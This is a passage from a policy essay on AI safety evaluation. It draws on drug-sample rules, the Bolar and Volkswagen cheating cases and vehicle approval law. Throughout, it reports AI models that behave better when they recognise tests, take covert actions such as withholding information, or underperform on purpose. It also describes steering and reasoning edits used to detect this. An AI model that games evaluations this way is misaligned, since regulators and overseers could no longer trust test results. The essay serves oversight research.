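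Norvale-1 may have behaved better because it was being tested, and 9% may be its true rate, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

| Possible explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Norvale-1 recognises the tests and behaves better in them | Its rate rises towards 9% when testers suppress its awareness, and is also near 9% in comparable real use |
| The missing documents included lessons in good behaviour | Norvale-1 stays near 2% in comparable real use, while the ablated model improves if Norvale restores only those lessons |
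| The ablated model is less capable | It does worse on ordinary tasks, and its transcripts show misunderstandings instead of bad choices |
| The models have different ideas of what the tests are for | The gap closes when testers tell both models the purpose |
| Separate training runs produce different models anyway | A model trained without a random selection of documents differs from Norvale-1 by a similar amount |

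A gap of 70 cases in 1,000 is too large for chance in the tests to be a likely explanation. With only 100 scenarios and the same rates, the counts would be 2 and 9, and two equally well-behaved models would show a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs, and doing so would be even harder for a company training a leading model. Norvale could instead train several small models on the same data and measure how much their behaviour varied, though larger models might vary more or less.

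Evaluators could start with the transcripts they already have. Suppose Norvale-1's internal states suggest that it recognised 800 of the 1,000 scenarios as tests. If awareness explains the gap, most of its 20 misbehaviours should be in the other 200 scenarios. Finding 18 in those 200 (9%) and 2 in the recognised 800 (0.25%) would fit this explanation very well. If awareness made no difference, evaluators would expect about 4 and 16. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios a model recognises may also be the ones where misbehaviour is most obviously wrong.

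They should run the same check on the ablated model. If it recognises as many tests as Norvale-1 does, the filter has failed and something else must explain the gap.

The best evidence would come from real use. Hsu and Arnesen matched test situations with similar decisions that models made for users, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference between the two. If Norvale-1 ignores safety warnings in 2% of comparable real cases, the regulator can largely disregard the 9%. This doesn't work for every danger. Few customers will give a model the chance to prevent its own shutdown, and a company can't wait for such cases before it releases a model.

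Until someone has done these checks, the regulator should treat the 9% as a reason to investigate Norvale-1, not as an estimate of how often it misbehaves. It should be equally careful if both models score 2%, because the ablated model may have recognised the tests too, or two effects of the missing documents may have cancelled out.

### Cheaper ways to deal with evaluation awareness

Testers can use a method called steering to try to suppress the deployed model's awareness of being tested. Researchers compare the model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests with its activity on prompts that look real, then push the activity away from the "test" pattern while the model works. Steering needs no new training run, and testers can run the same scenario on the same model with and without it.

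Anthropic found that steering increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on it in Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 mentioned less often that it was being tested. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* guesses that the newer model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. If so, Anthropic's training changes made good behaviour depend less on awareness without making awareness less common, which is arguably the better outcome.

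Steering may also have stopped Opus 4.5 from talking about tests without stopping it from recognising them. A reader replying to the post pointed out that steering can affect other traits, such as a model's willingness to say controversial things. To check for side effects, testers could also push the model's internal activity in a random direction with equal force. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the disturbance was responsible, not the loss of awareness.

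Another method is to edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, then let it continue. Covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another experiment, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than comparing separately trained models, because the weights stayed the same and only the reasoning changed.

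Editing works only on thoughts that the model writes down. Anthropic found unspoken signs of awareness in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken ones. Removing the written passages would have left most of that awareness in place.

Outside testers usually can't use either method, because companies seldom let them edit a model's reasoning or change its internal activity. Apollo recommends parity, meaning that a company that steers its models in its own tests would offer external evaluators an equivalent. The evaluators would not need the weights, because the company could provide a switch that turns the steering on. This would be more like requiring the company to share a tool it already has than requiring it to build a new one.

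A developer could also train its models to cooperate with evaluation, which means behaving the same way whether or not they notice a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models on invented documents about cooperation for this purpose. In five of seven settings, this training closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. With GPT-4.1-mini, a 5% gap disappeared. Similar training on unrelated documents left the gap unchanged, and documents encouraging the opposite of cooperation widened it to 20%.

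These results are promising, but they depend on the researchers having a "deployment" setting that the model treats as real. A more capable model might recognise both settings as tests and behave well in each, so there would appear to be no gap between them. Training for consistency might also teach a model to leave out of its written reasoning that it may be in a test. One suggested remedy is to reward only the model's final actions, so that this omission earns no reward.

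Cooperation training is useful to a regulator only if the deployed model receives it. If Norvale trained a separate version to cooperate, evaluators would learn how that version behaves but would still have to find out whether Norvale-1 behaves the same way.

For evaluation awareness, a regulator should first ask for comparisons with real use and for steering or edited reasoning on the deployed model. It could reasonably require developers to share any models they have already trained with data left out, and to train pairs of small models, with and without the filter, when they rely on a filter as a safeguard. It would be premature to require a full-scale test-ignorant model. A developer or a publicly funded laboratory should first show, on a model capable enough to recognise tests, that leaving the documents out makes it recognise fewer tests.

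## What medicines regulation requires companies to make and keep for testing

US medicines law requires testers to keep samples of the exact product they tested, and it sometimes requires a company to make a version of a drug that it would not otherwise make. The rules on samples are a good precedent for requiring AI developers to keep the model versions that produced their safety results. The law is a weaker precedent for requiring developers to build special versions, because Congress excuses drug companies that have tried and failed to make theirs. Medicines law is least useful as a guide to security, because a stolen capsule does far less harm than a stolen copy of a model.

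The table matches four kinds of test product to the model variant each most resembles.

| Test product | Closest model variant | Who makes it | Who holds it | What happens if it is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve sample of a tested drug | Checkpoint behind a safety result | The drug's manufacturer | The laboratory or clinic that ran the test | The regulator can refuse or withdraw approval |
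| Children's formulation | Helpful-only model that the developer has not yet made | The company seeking approval | The company and its trial sites | The regulator can publish a letter and treat the drug as misbranded |
| Matching placebo | Data-ablated model | The company or its contractor | The trial sites | The trial may not count as good evidence |
| High doses and tampered tablets | Deployed model whose refusals evaluators have trained away | The company supplies the drug and the testers push it past normal use | The testing site | The company must collect more data, or can't claim that the drug deters abuse |

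### How generic-drug makers cheated

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug. Its manufacturer does not have to repeat the original clinical trials but usually has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the two products deliver the drug to the body in the same way. Volunteers typically take both products at different times, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug reaches their blood.

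In the 1980s, some generic drug companies passed the test comparing their product with the brand-name drug by sending the laboratory the brand-name drug in disguise. Vitarine put Dyazide, a blood pressure medicine made by SmithKline, inside its own capsules, according to Citeline's *PARs Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*. Bolar also substituted Dyazide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Bolar's version in August 1987, and Bolar sold more than $65 million worth between February 1988 and April 1989, according to The Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted*.

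Samples left over from the test exposed Bolar's deception. PharmaKinetics, a Baltimore laboratory, had tested both Vitarine's and Bolar's drugs and had kept some of Bolar's capsules. When its chief scientific officer, Mark Perkal, heard about Vitarine in June 1989, he looked at those capsules and found that they were closer in colour to SmithKline's product than to Bolar's own.

According to The Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty*, two Bolar officials came to Baltimore on June 27, admitted the substitution and asked Perkal to let them replace the capsules before FDA collected them. They threatened to withdraw Bolar's business and leave its bills unpaid. Perkal refused repeatedly, flew with them to New York to consult his rabbi, and then gave in. One of the officials switched the capsules on June 28, and FDA investigators collected them on June 30.

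Perkal told the government the truth in December 1990. He later received four months of home detention, and Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 counts of fraud and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. According to The Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*, the judge thought Perkal had mainly feared financial ruin, because more than half of PharmaKinetics' business came from testing Bolar's products.

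PharmaKinetics had caught Bolar once before, in 1982, when it refused to test some tablets because they looked like the brand-name drug Mellaril. Bolar then sent others that seemed genuine. The FDA did not find the laboratory's letter about this until its investigation seven years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989). An AI evaluator who suspects that a company has supplied the wrong version should therefore have to tell the regulator as well as the company.

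The scandal also involved FDA. Par and its subsidiary Quad pleaded guilty to offering bribes to FDA chemists, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*. A former investigator recalled in an FDA oral history (2001) that prosecutors had charged five agency employees.

The FDA found no evidence that the fraud had put dangerous drugs on the market. Its commissioner said the 30 leading generics were safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*. But the agency had lost its main reason for trusting the companies' test results, and that was enough to justify a new rule. Congress added a harsher penalty with the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which lets the government bar offenders from the drug approval process.

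### What the testing site must keep

The FDA issued an interim rule on samples in November 1990 and made it final in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993). The drug company sends the testing site enough of both products for the study and for the reserve samples. The site then chooses at random which containers to keep. The company can't set the samples aside itself, since it could then send one product for testing and another for storage.

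The site must keep enough of the product for FDA to run every release test (the checks a manufacturer makes before it sells a batch) five times. FDA wanted a simple way to set the quantity, with enough left over to repeat the whole study if necessary, and did not plan to run the release tests.

The site must keep the samples for at least five years after FDA approves the drug, or five years after the study if FDA does not approve it. Companies asked for shorter periods and pointed out that many drugs would expire before the five years were up. FDA answered that questions might arise after approval, and that even an expired tablet can show which company made it, because manufacturers use different binders and fillers. It also refused waivers for drugs that were expensive or hard to produce.

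FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $100,000 a year across 360 applications, or less than $300 each. Almost all of that was for buying extra brand-name drugs.

FDA has since relaxed the quantity requirement. *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) explains that modern methods need less material, so FDA generally accepts 30 single-dose units or three multi-dose units of each product. The agency still often finds no reserve samples at testing sites. Many sites have sent them back to the drug company, and some doctors who run studies in their own clinics don't realise that the rule covers them. FDA may then ignore a site's data, which can force the company to repeat the study.

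The closest known case of substitution in AI is milder than Bolar's. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, unlike the one it released. Meta had called it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. If a safety evaluator tested such a version, a regulator would need a saved copy to find out how much the difference mattered.

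FDA's reasoning about time also supports starting a checkpoint's retention period at the model's release. If the period started at the test, it could end while the model was still new to the public.

But the rule would not have prevented the switch at PharmaKinetics. The laboratory already had the samples, and it let Bolar replace them because it depended on Bolar for money. FDA now recommends that sites record who enters the storage area, when and why, and it normally collects samples itself during an inspection before approval. Many AI evaluators also depend on developers, at least for access to the next model, so a regulator shouldn't rely on an evaluator alone to keep the evidence secure.

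Keeping samples also doesn't stop a laboratory from inventing results. FDA concluded that years of studies by Cetero, a Houston laboratory, might be worthless because of violations there. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that about 100 approved drugs had relied at least partly on Cetero's work. A saved model is easier to retest than a saved drug, because FDA would need new volunteers to repeat a bioequivalence study, while an evaluator can often rerun a model's test in days.

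### Versions that a company must make for children

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 is the closest precedent for requiring companies to build a special version of a product for testing. A company that seeks US approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration must usually also study the drug in children. The studies must use a suitable formulation for each age group. If the adult product is a large tablet, the company may have to develop a liquid for small children.

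FDA's 1998 Pediatric Rule let the agency require companies to study drugs in children and, in some cases, to develop a children's formulation. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002 because Congress had not given FDA that power, and Congress granted it the next year. If an AI regulator used a general power to evaluate models to order a company to build a variant, a court might strike down the order for the same reason.

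The Act has several exceptions. FDA can postpone the children's studies so that they don't delay a drug that is ready for adults. It can waive them if they would be impossible or highly impracticable, or if the drug would probably be unsafe or ineffective in children. It can also waive them if the company shows that "reasonable attempts" to make the necessary formulation have failed.

That last waiver covers only the age groups that need the missing formulation, so a company that can't make a liquid for babies must still study its tablets in teenagers. The company must also document why it couldn't make the formulation, and FDA publishes the explanation if it grants the waiver. Other companies can then judge whether the attempt was serious, and FDA can notice if a competitor succeeds. A duty to build a helpful-only model could include a similar waiver.

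FDA has few ways to punish a company that misses its deadline. It can send a letter, publish it with the company's reply, and treat the drug as misbranded, which allows some enforcement action. It can't withdraw the drug's approval for this reason alone, presumably because adults would lose a useful medicine.

The Act supports the general idea that a company may have to make another version of its product so that a regulator can learn about risks the main version doesn't reveal. But doctors can use a children's formulation to treat children after testing, whereas nobody should use a helpful-only model outside testing. A developer could fairly say that Congress imposed the burden on drug companies for the sake of patients who would take the new version.

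Placebos are a partial answer to that objection, because companies make them only for testing. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, so the placebo must look and often taste like the real product. US rules accept several kinds of comparison, including a different dose or another treatment, and a company can often run a trial without a placebo. If it uses a placebo that doesn't match the drug, patients may guess what they are taking, and the FDA may give the results little weight.

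A data-ablated model resembles a placebo because the developer leaves out one ingredient and compares the results. A manufacturer can easily leave the active ingredient out of a capsule and knows exactly what has changed, but leaving documents out of pretraining is expensive and can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, as Tice and colleagues found when they removed text about AI. The use of placebos therefore supports the experimental design but is little help in deciding whether a regulator should require a large data-ablated model.

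### Testing a drug beyond normal use

Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm only when too much builds up in the blood. Terfenadine, an allergy medicine, was safe for most people at normal doses. But a few patients died after also taking an antifungal or antibiotic that stopped their bodies from breaking terfenadine down. The drug left the US market in the late 1990s.

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan follow ICH E14, a guideline first adopted in 2005. It recommends that companies measure a drug's effect on the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the lower chambers contract and then electrically reset. If it is safe, volunteers should receive enough of the drug to reach "substantial multiples" of the highest level expected in normal treatment. The result counts as negative if the data rule out an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds or more. A normal QT interval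 is about 400 milliseconds.

A drug with a positive result can still be approved, but the company usually has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, and the label may carry a warning. An AI regulator could likewise treat a high helpful-only score as a reason for extra precautions rather than an automatic ban.

In the heart studies, some volunteers normally receive a different drug that is known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study doesn't detect that effect, its failure to find a problem with the new drug means little. AI evaluators could copy this check by running their test on a model they know has the dangerous ability. If that model also scores low, the test or the elicitation is at fault.

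Tests of abuse-deterrent opioids are more like attempts to remove a model's refusals. These painkillers are designed to be hard to crush or inject. FDA's 2015 guidance recommends that laboratories try to defeat the protection as misusers might, and compare the drug with a version without the protection. Researchers then measure how quickly the tampered drug enters the blood. They also ask volunteers who have used opioids recreationally how much they like the drug's effect.

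If the protection proves weak, the company can still seek approval for the drug, but it can't advertise it as abuse-deterrent. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from advertising its safeguards as tamper-resistant until evaluators had tried to remove them.

A regulator needs evidence from real use as well as such tests, because a safeguard that blocks one kind of misuse can push people towards another. Endo changed its opioid painkiller Opana ER in 2012 to make it harder to crush. FDA refused to let the company describe it as abuse-deterrent. Many misusers then switched from snorting the drug to injecting it, which contributed to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana. Endo withdrew the drug in 2017 at FDA's request.

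### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

A reserve sample is the same substance as the product that testers used, and a high-dose study usually tests the ordinary drug. But a helpful-only or data-ablated model differs from the deployed model by design, so the regulator has to ask how far results from one apply to the other.

Drug regulators face this problem too when a company changes its product. If the version a company wants to sell differs from the one in its main clinical trials, the company may have to run a bioequivalence study comparing the two, and the 1993 rule requires samples of both. The study tests fidelity against a fixed pass mark. According to *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics*, the usual standard is that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the products must lie between 0.80 and 1.25, both for the peak level of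 the drug in the blood and for total exposure over time.

For example, a new version would pass if it produced a peak 0.95 times as high as the old one, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.03. A version with a ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.78 to 0.93 would fail, because the true ratio could plausibly be below 0.80.

There is no agreed limit of this kind for models. On OpenAI's protein test, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.875 times as high as Astra, which would fall within the drug limits before allowing for uncertainty. But there is no evidence that a gap of this size matters equally for models and drugs. Some experts also consider the drug limits too loose for medicines where a small change in dose can cause harm, although better-controlled studies have not found worse results in patients. FDA was still revising its statistical advice in *Statistical Approaches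 to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026).

Most AI tests also lack an agreed threshold for danger. OpenAI chose its own warning levels for Astra, and another company could choose different ones. Until regulators agree on common tests, they can use variants to investigate a model but will find it hard to approve or refuse one automatically based on the results.

Another difference is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody has changed a file. Bolar had to physically replace its drug to get a false result, and a chemist could detect the replacement. A saved copy of a model can prove that evaluators tested the right one, but if the model deliberately underperformed in the original test, the copy may do so again.

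The FDA also has more leverage than most AI regulators because companies need its approval before they can sell a new drug. It can withhold that approval until a company supplies a missing sample or study. Most AI developers can release a model without a regulator's approval, so a duty to supply variants would need another penalty, such as a fine or a suspension of sales.

The most serious difference concerns theft. If 30 capsules are stolen, the laboratory can see that they are missing, and the thief has only those 30. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without removing the original file, then run the model on many computers and share it with thousands of people.

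Medicines law covers dangerous samples. Some reserve samples are controlled substances, which many clinics have no authority to hold. FDA did not exempt these drugs from the 1993 rule. It told holders to comply with the narcotics laws and let laboratories pay an independent company to store samples. But these precautions rest on the assumption that a thief could take only a small, fixed amount.

An AI rule therefore shouldn't copy FDA's practice of leaving samples with each testing site. If five evaluators each kept the weights of a helpful-only model from Norvale, the fictional company, a thief would have five more places to attack. But if Norvale kept the only copy, it could replace that copy, which is the risk FDA wanted to avoid.

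To reduce both risks, Norvale could keep the weights and the regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the weights. An independent person would have to calculate it when the evaluators ran their test, to make sure it came from the model they were using. If Norvale later handed over a different file, the fingerprints wouldn't match, so the regulator could detect a switch like Bolar's without storing a dangerous model itself. It would still need a penalty for a company that said it had lost the file.

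## What vehicle approval requires manufacturers to build and submit for testing

Bolar had to swap its capsules by hand to cheat in a drug test, but Volkswagen automated its cheating with software in the cars it sold. The software detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and kept the exhaust clean until the test ended, but let the car pollute far more on the road.

Vehicle law is a good precedent for requiring a company to submit its product, explain its software and accept later checks on what it sells. It also requires manufacturers to build a few things mainly for testing. It is less useful as a precedent for dealing with evaluation awareness, because a car detects a test only if an engineer has programmed it to.

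### How a new car gets approved in Europe

Carmakers can't sell a new kind of car in the EU until a national authority has approved its "type", a group of vehicles that share certain basic features. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The maker applies to one authority in one country and submits a folder of technical information. If that authority refuses, the maker can't try the same type elsewhere.
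2. The authority and its testers can examine the car's software and algorithms, and can ask the maker to explain them.
3. The maker supplies the vehicles that the tests require, which must be representative of the type.
4. A technical service, usually a laboratory that the authority has designated, runs the tests. Where the rules allow a range of test conditions, it can pick any value in the range.
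5. The authority issues a certificate if the type passes and the maker has shown that it can keep its production cars the same. It must refuse if the car meets every requirement but still poses a serious risk.
6. The maker certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. The authority checks samples from the maker's premises, at least once every three years unless other rules set a different frequency.
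7. Each country tests vehicles already on the market. It must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five.

A country with two million new registrations would therefore have to run at least 50 tests, ten of them on emissions.

The European Commission can also run its own tests. It chooses production cars, and the maker must supply them for fair compensation. If the Commission hires a technical service, it can't use the one that did the original test. The maker must also hand over, free of charge, all the settings needed to repeat the original test conditions.

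Most of this is a duty to share, since the manufacturer submits cars it was going to build anyway. The regulation doesn't require anyone to store the test cars. The authority keeps the paperwork for ten years after the approval expires, and it can always get another car while production continues. An AI developer's deployed model is just as easy to get while customers are using it, but an old checkpoint isn't, so EU vehicle law is a clearer precedent for keeping records than for keeping checkpoints.

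The regulation's rule on changes would work well for AI. A manufacturer must report any change to the details in its file, and the authority decides whether to repeat tests. If Norvale, the fictional AI company, trained its model further after an evaluator had tested it, a similar rule would let the regulator decide whether the results still applied.

### How the United States tests cars for safety

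Under US safety law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards instead of seeking government approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of them afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, the agency buys new cars from dealers through competitive bids, so that the test cars are the same as those consumers can buy, and pays independent laboratories to test them. When a car fails, the maker can examine it and question the laboratory's staff before the agency decides whether to press for a recall.

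NHTSA (2020) explained that its test procedures govern its own testing, and that manufacturers don't have to design vehicles so that the agency can test them that way. For example, a procedure might require pressing the brake pedal, which is impossible in a driverless car without pedals. The manufacturer must still certify that the car meets the standard, but doesn't have to add pedals for the test. By that logic, Norvale would have to show that its model was safe, but wouldn't have to make a helpful-only version for the regulator to test.

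Buying test cars from dealers makes it hard for a manufacturer to prepare a special car for the regulator. An AI evaluator could do the same by opening an ordinary customer account, but the account would give access only to the deployed model.

### Vehicles, modes and airframes for testing

US emissions law is stricter than US safety law. A maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car. eCFR's *Emission data vehicle selection*, a section of the federal regulations amended in February 2026, requires an "emission data vehicle" for each group of similar cars. That vehicle must have the configuration likely to do worst in the exhaust tests, with the effect of air conditioning taken into account.

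Another section, Counsel Stack's *Durability data vehicle selection*, covers cars whose emissions get worse with age. The manufacturer must choose the configuration it expects to deteriorate most. It can then age the car by driving it a long way on a track or rollers, or age the exhaust system separately on a bench.

A manufacturer may build or prepare these vehicles solely for testing, but the vehicles represent the worst of what it plans to sell. AI developers do not plan to sell helpful-only models, so these rules are only a partial precedent for requiring developers to build them.

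The maker also uses its own "good engineering judgment" to choose the worst configuration, so it could pick a convenient one. Some US rules give makers less discretion. Under a motorcycle rule on eCFR, the EPA selects the test fleet. Under a heavy-duty vehicle rule reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a maker generally can't fit an option that affects emissions to the test vehicle if it expects to fit that option to 33% or less of the vehicle line. Otherwise, it could make the whole line look cleaner by testing with a device that few customers would buy.

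The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), which the Euro 7 rules are replacing in stages, lets carmakers provide a special mode for laboratory emissions tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The mode turns off systems that could disrupt the test. A stability system, for example, might detect that only two wheels are moving and respond as if the car were skidding by cutting the power. The maker must tell the authority which devices the mode disables and why, and the mode must not alter anything that affects emissions or fuel consumption under the test conditions. A later EU amendment added provisions on how cars coast in dynamometer operation, to reduce makers' flexibility in testing.

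This is a useful precedent for AI variants. A test mode may remove an obstacle to the measurement, but it must not change what the test measures. Removing refusals is therefore acceptable when testing what a model knows, but not when testing how often it helps criminals.

Aircraft makers go further and build some airframes only for ground tests. US and European rules require a large airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. To check this, engineers pull the wings upwards with jacks, sometimes until they break. In 2006, an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load, slightly below the requirement, and Airbus strengthened the design.

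An airframe of this kind is a closer precedent for a duty to build, because the maker spends a lot on something it can't sell. But the rules let a maker rely on calculations if experience has shown them to be reliable for that kind of structure. An AI rule could likewise excuse a developer from building a variant if the developer had another reliable way to answer the regulator's question.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

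In 2006, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Its engineers found that they couldn't meet the new US limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and lung disease, and still make a car that enough people would buy. A statement of facts that Volkswagen later agreed on with the U.S. Department of Justice describes what the engineers did instead.

US regulators tested cars with standard, published patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise them. According to the government's violation notice, which Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes, the software also used steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure to detect tests. When it detected one, the car ran in a "dyno" mode that met the emissions limit. Otherwise, it ran in a "street" mode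 that greatly reduced its emission controls.

Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained their exhaust systems. They changed the software so that each car started in street mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made the software rely more on steering-wheel movement to detect tests, since a car on test rollers doesn't need to be steered. The company put the new software into cars customers already owned, through updates it described as improvements. Volkswagen had made its cars better at cheating on tests after they were approved, which is a good reason to make AI developers report later changes too.

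Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated on emissions tests of a larger engine. Its cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, but injected less of it on the road than in tests. Injecting the full amount on the road would have required more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space.

### How road tests exposed the difference

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without access to Volkswagen's software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, asked them to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

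For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on city, motorway and mountain routes in California. They also drove one car almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified two of the three as Volkswagens. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

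| Car | In the laboratory | On the California routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts couldn't explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. Hills might have explained some of it, since the third car also had high emissions on them. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars, and they couldn't tell from their measurements why the two Volkswagens emitted so much more outside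 the laboratory.

Regulators took about a year and a half to uncover the cheating. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, while CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. CARB and the EPA could also put pressure on the company by refusing to certify its 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later. It disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

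The case of Audi's larger engine shows why regulators shouldn't rely on a company's answers. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi's staff gave that assurance on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November, Audi admitted that the engine's software included an illegal "defeat device".

CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported that roughly 482,000 cars with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reported that cars with larger engines emitted up to nine times the limit and brought the total number of cars to about 590,000. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, in addition to civil settlements worth many billions more.

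### What regulators changed afterwards

A week after accusing Volkswagen of using defeat devices, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for them, and it didn't tell manufacturers what the extra tests would be. Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

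The EU was already preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) had analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, partly with data from members of the Commission's working group on such tests. New types of car have had to pass a road test since September 2017. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, but the EU later reduced this margin. Another European Commission regulation revised the checks on cars already in use and introduced devices that record how much fuel or electricity a car uses.

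Many stakeholders also called for wider reform after the Volkswagen scandal, as the European Commission (2016) noted when it proposed what became Regulation 2018/858. The new law gave the Commission its testing powers. It also bans cars designed to meet the rules in tests but break them in normal use, and it invalidates any approval that a maker obtained by making false declarations or withholding important data.

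Since 2016, the EU has also required manufacturers to give the approval authority a confidential account of their emission strategies. The account explains when the software changes the emission controls, which settings it alters and why. The authority can mark and date the version it reviewed, then let the manufacturer keep the document. This lets the authority detect later changes without storing the confidential information, much as a digital fingerprint of an AI model's weights would.

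A similar disclosure duty could suit AI developers. Norvale might have to tell the regulator confidentially whether it had trained its model on scenarios that resemble safety tests, or whether its filters treated evaluators' accounts differently. But this duty wouldn't catch a dishonest company by itself. American law already required makers to describe and justify every device that altered their emission controls, and Volkswagen left its software out. The duty made the omission illegal, which helped the government punish the company once the road tests had exposed the gap.

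### Choosing the test version and checking the product

A manufacturer that chooses the test specimen can pick one that makes its product look better than it is. Norvale could submit a helpful-only model that had lost some of its skill in chemistry, just as a carmaker could submit a car with an exhaust-cleaning device that few of its cars have. American regulators address this by requiring the worst case, which for an AI capability test would be the version that performs dangerous tasks best.

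Engineers can often predict which car in a group will pollute most from its weight, engine and equipment, but AI developers find it harder to predict which version of a model will be most dangerous. When there is doubt, regulators should require developers to report results from several versions, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, instead of relying on the developer's judgement about which is worst.

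Selecting test cars fairly would not have caught Volkswagen. All of its diesel cars for the US market carried software that changed how they ran during emissions tests, so a car the EPA picked at random from any dealer would still have passed in the laboratory. The two cars that CARB tested had already covered thousands of miles, and both passed. Careful selection protects a regulator from an unusual specimen, but the regulator needs another kind of check for a product that behaves differently in tests.

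Road tests provided a check on the official diesel emissions test because they measured cars in normal use. Such a check is especially important when the official test uses a special specimen or mode, since a good result may then be weak evidence about the product customers get. A few hours of driving were enough because a diesel car emits NOx on every trip, but an AI model's most worrying behaviour may be very rare. If a model sabotaged one real task in 100,000, an evaluator who examined 1,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen.

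Normal use also can't confirm the dangerous knowledge that a helpful-only model reveals, because the deployed model should refuse to share it.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Models are easier to check than cars in one respect. No two cars are exactly alike, so authorities have to test samples from the production line. Copies of a model's weights are identical, and a fingerprint can confirm this. Matching weights don't prove that the whole product is the same, though, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show.

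The most important difference between cars and AI models is that a model can learn to recognise tests during training, including from public documents about them, without anyone at the company intending it. Volkswagen's engineers had to study the published driving patterns and write software that recognised the test. They argued about it in meetings and left emails that prosecutors could use as evidence.

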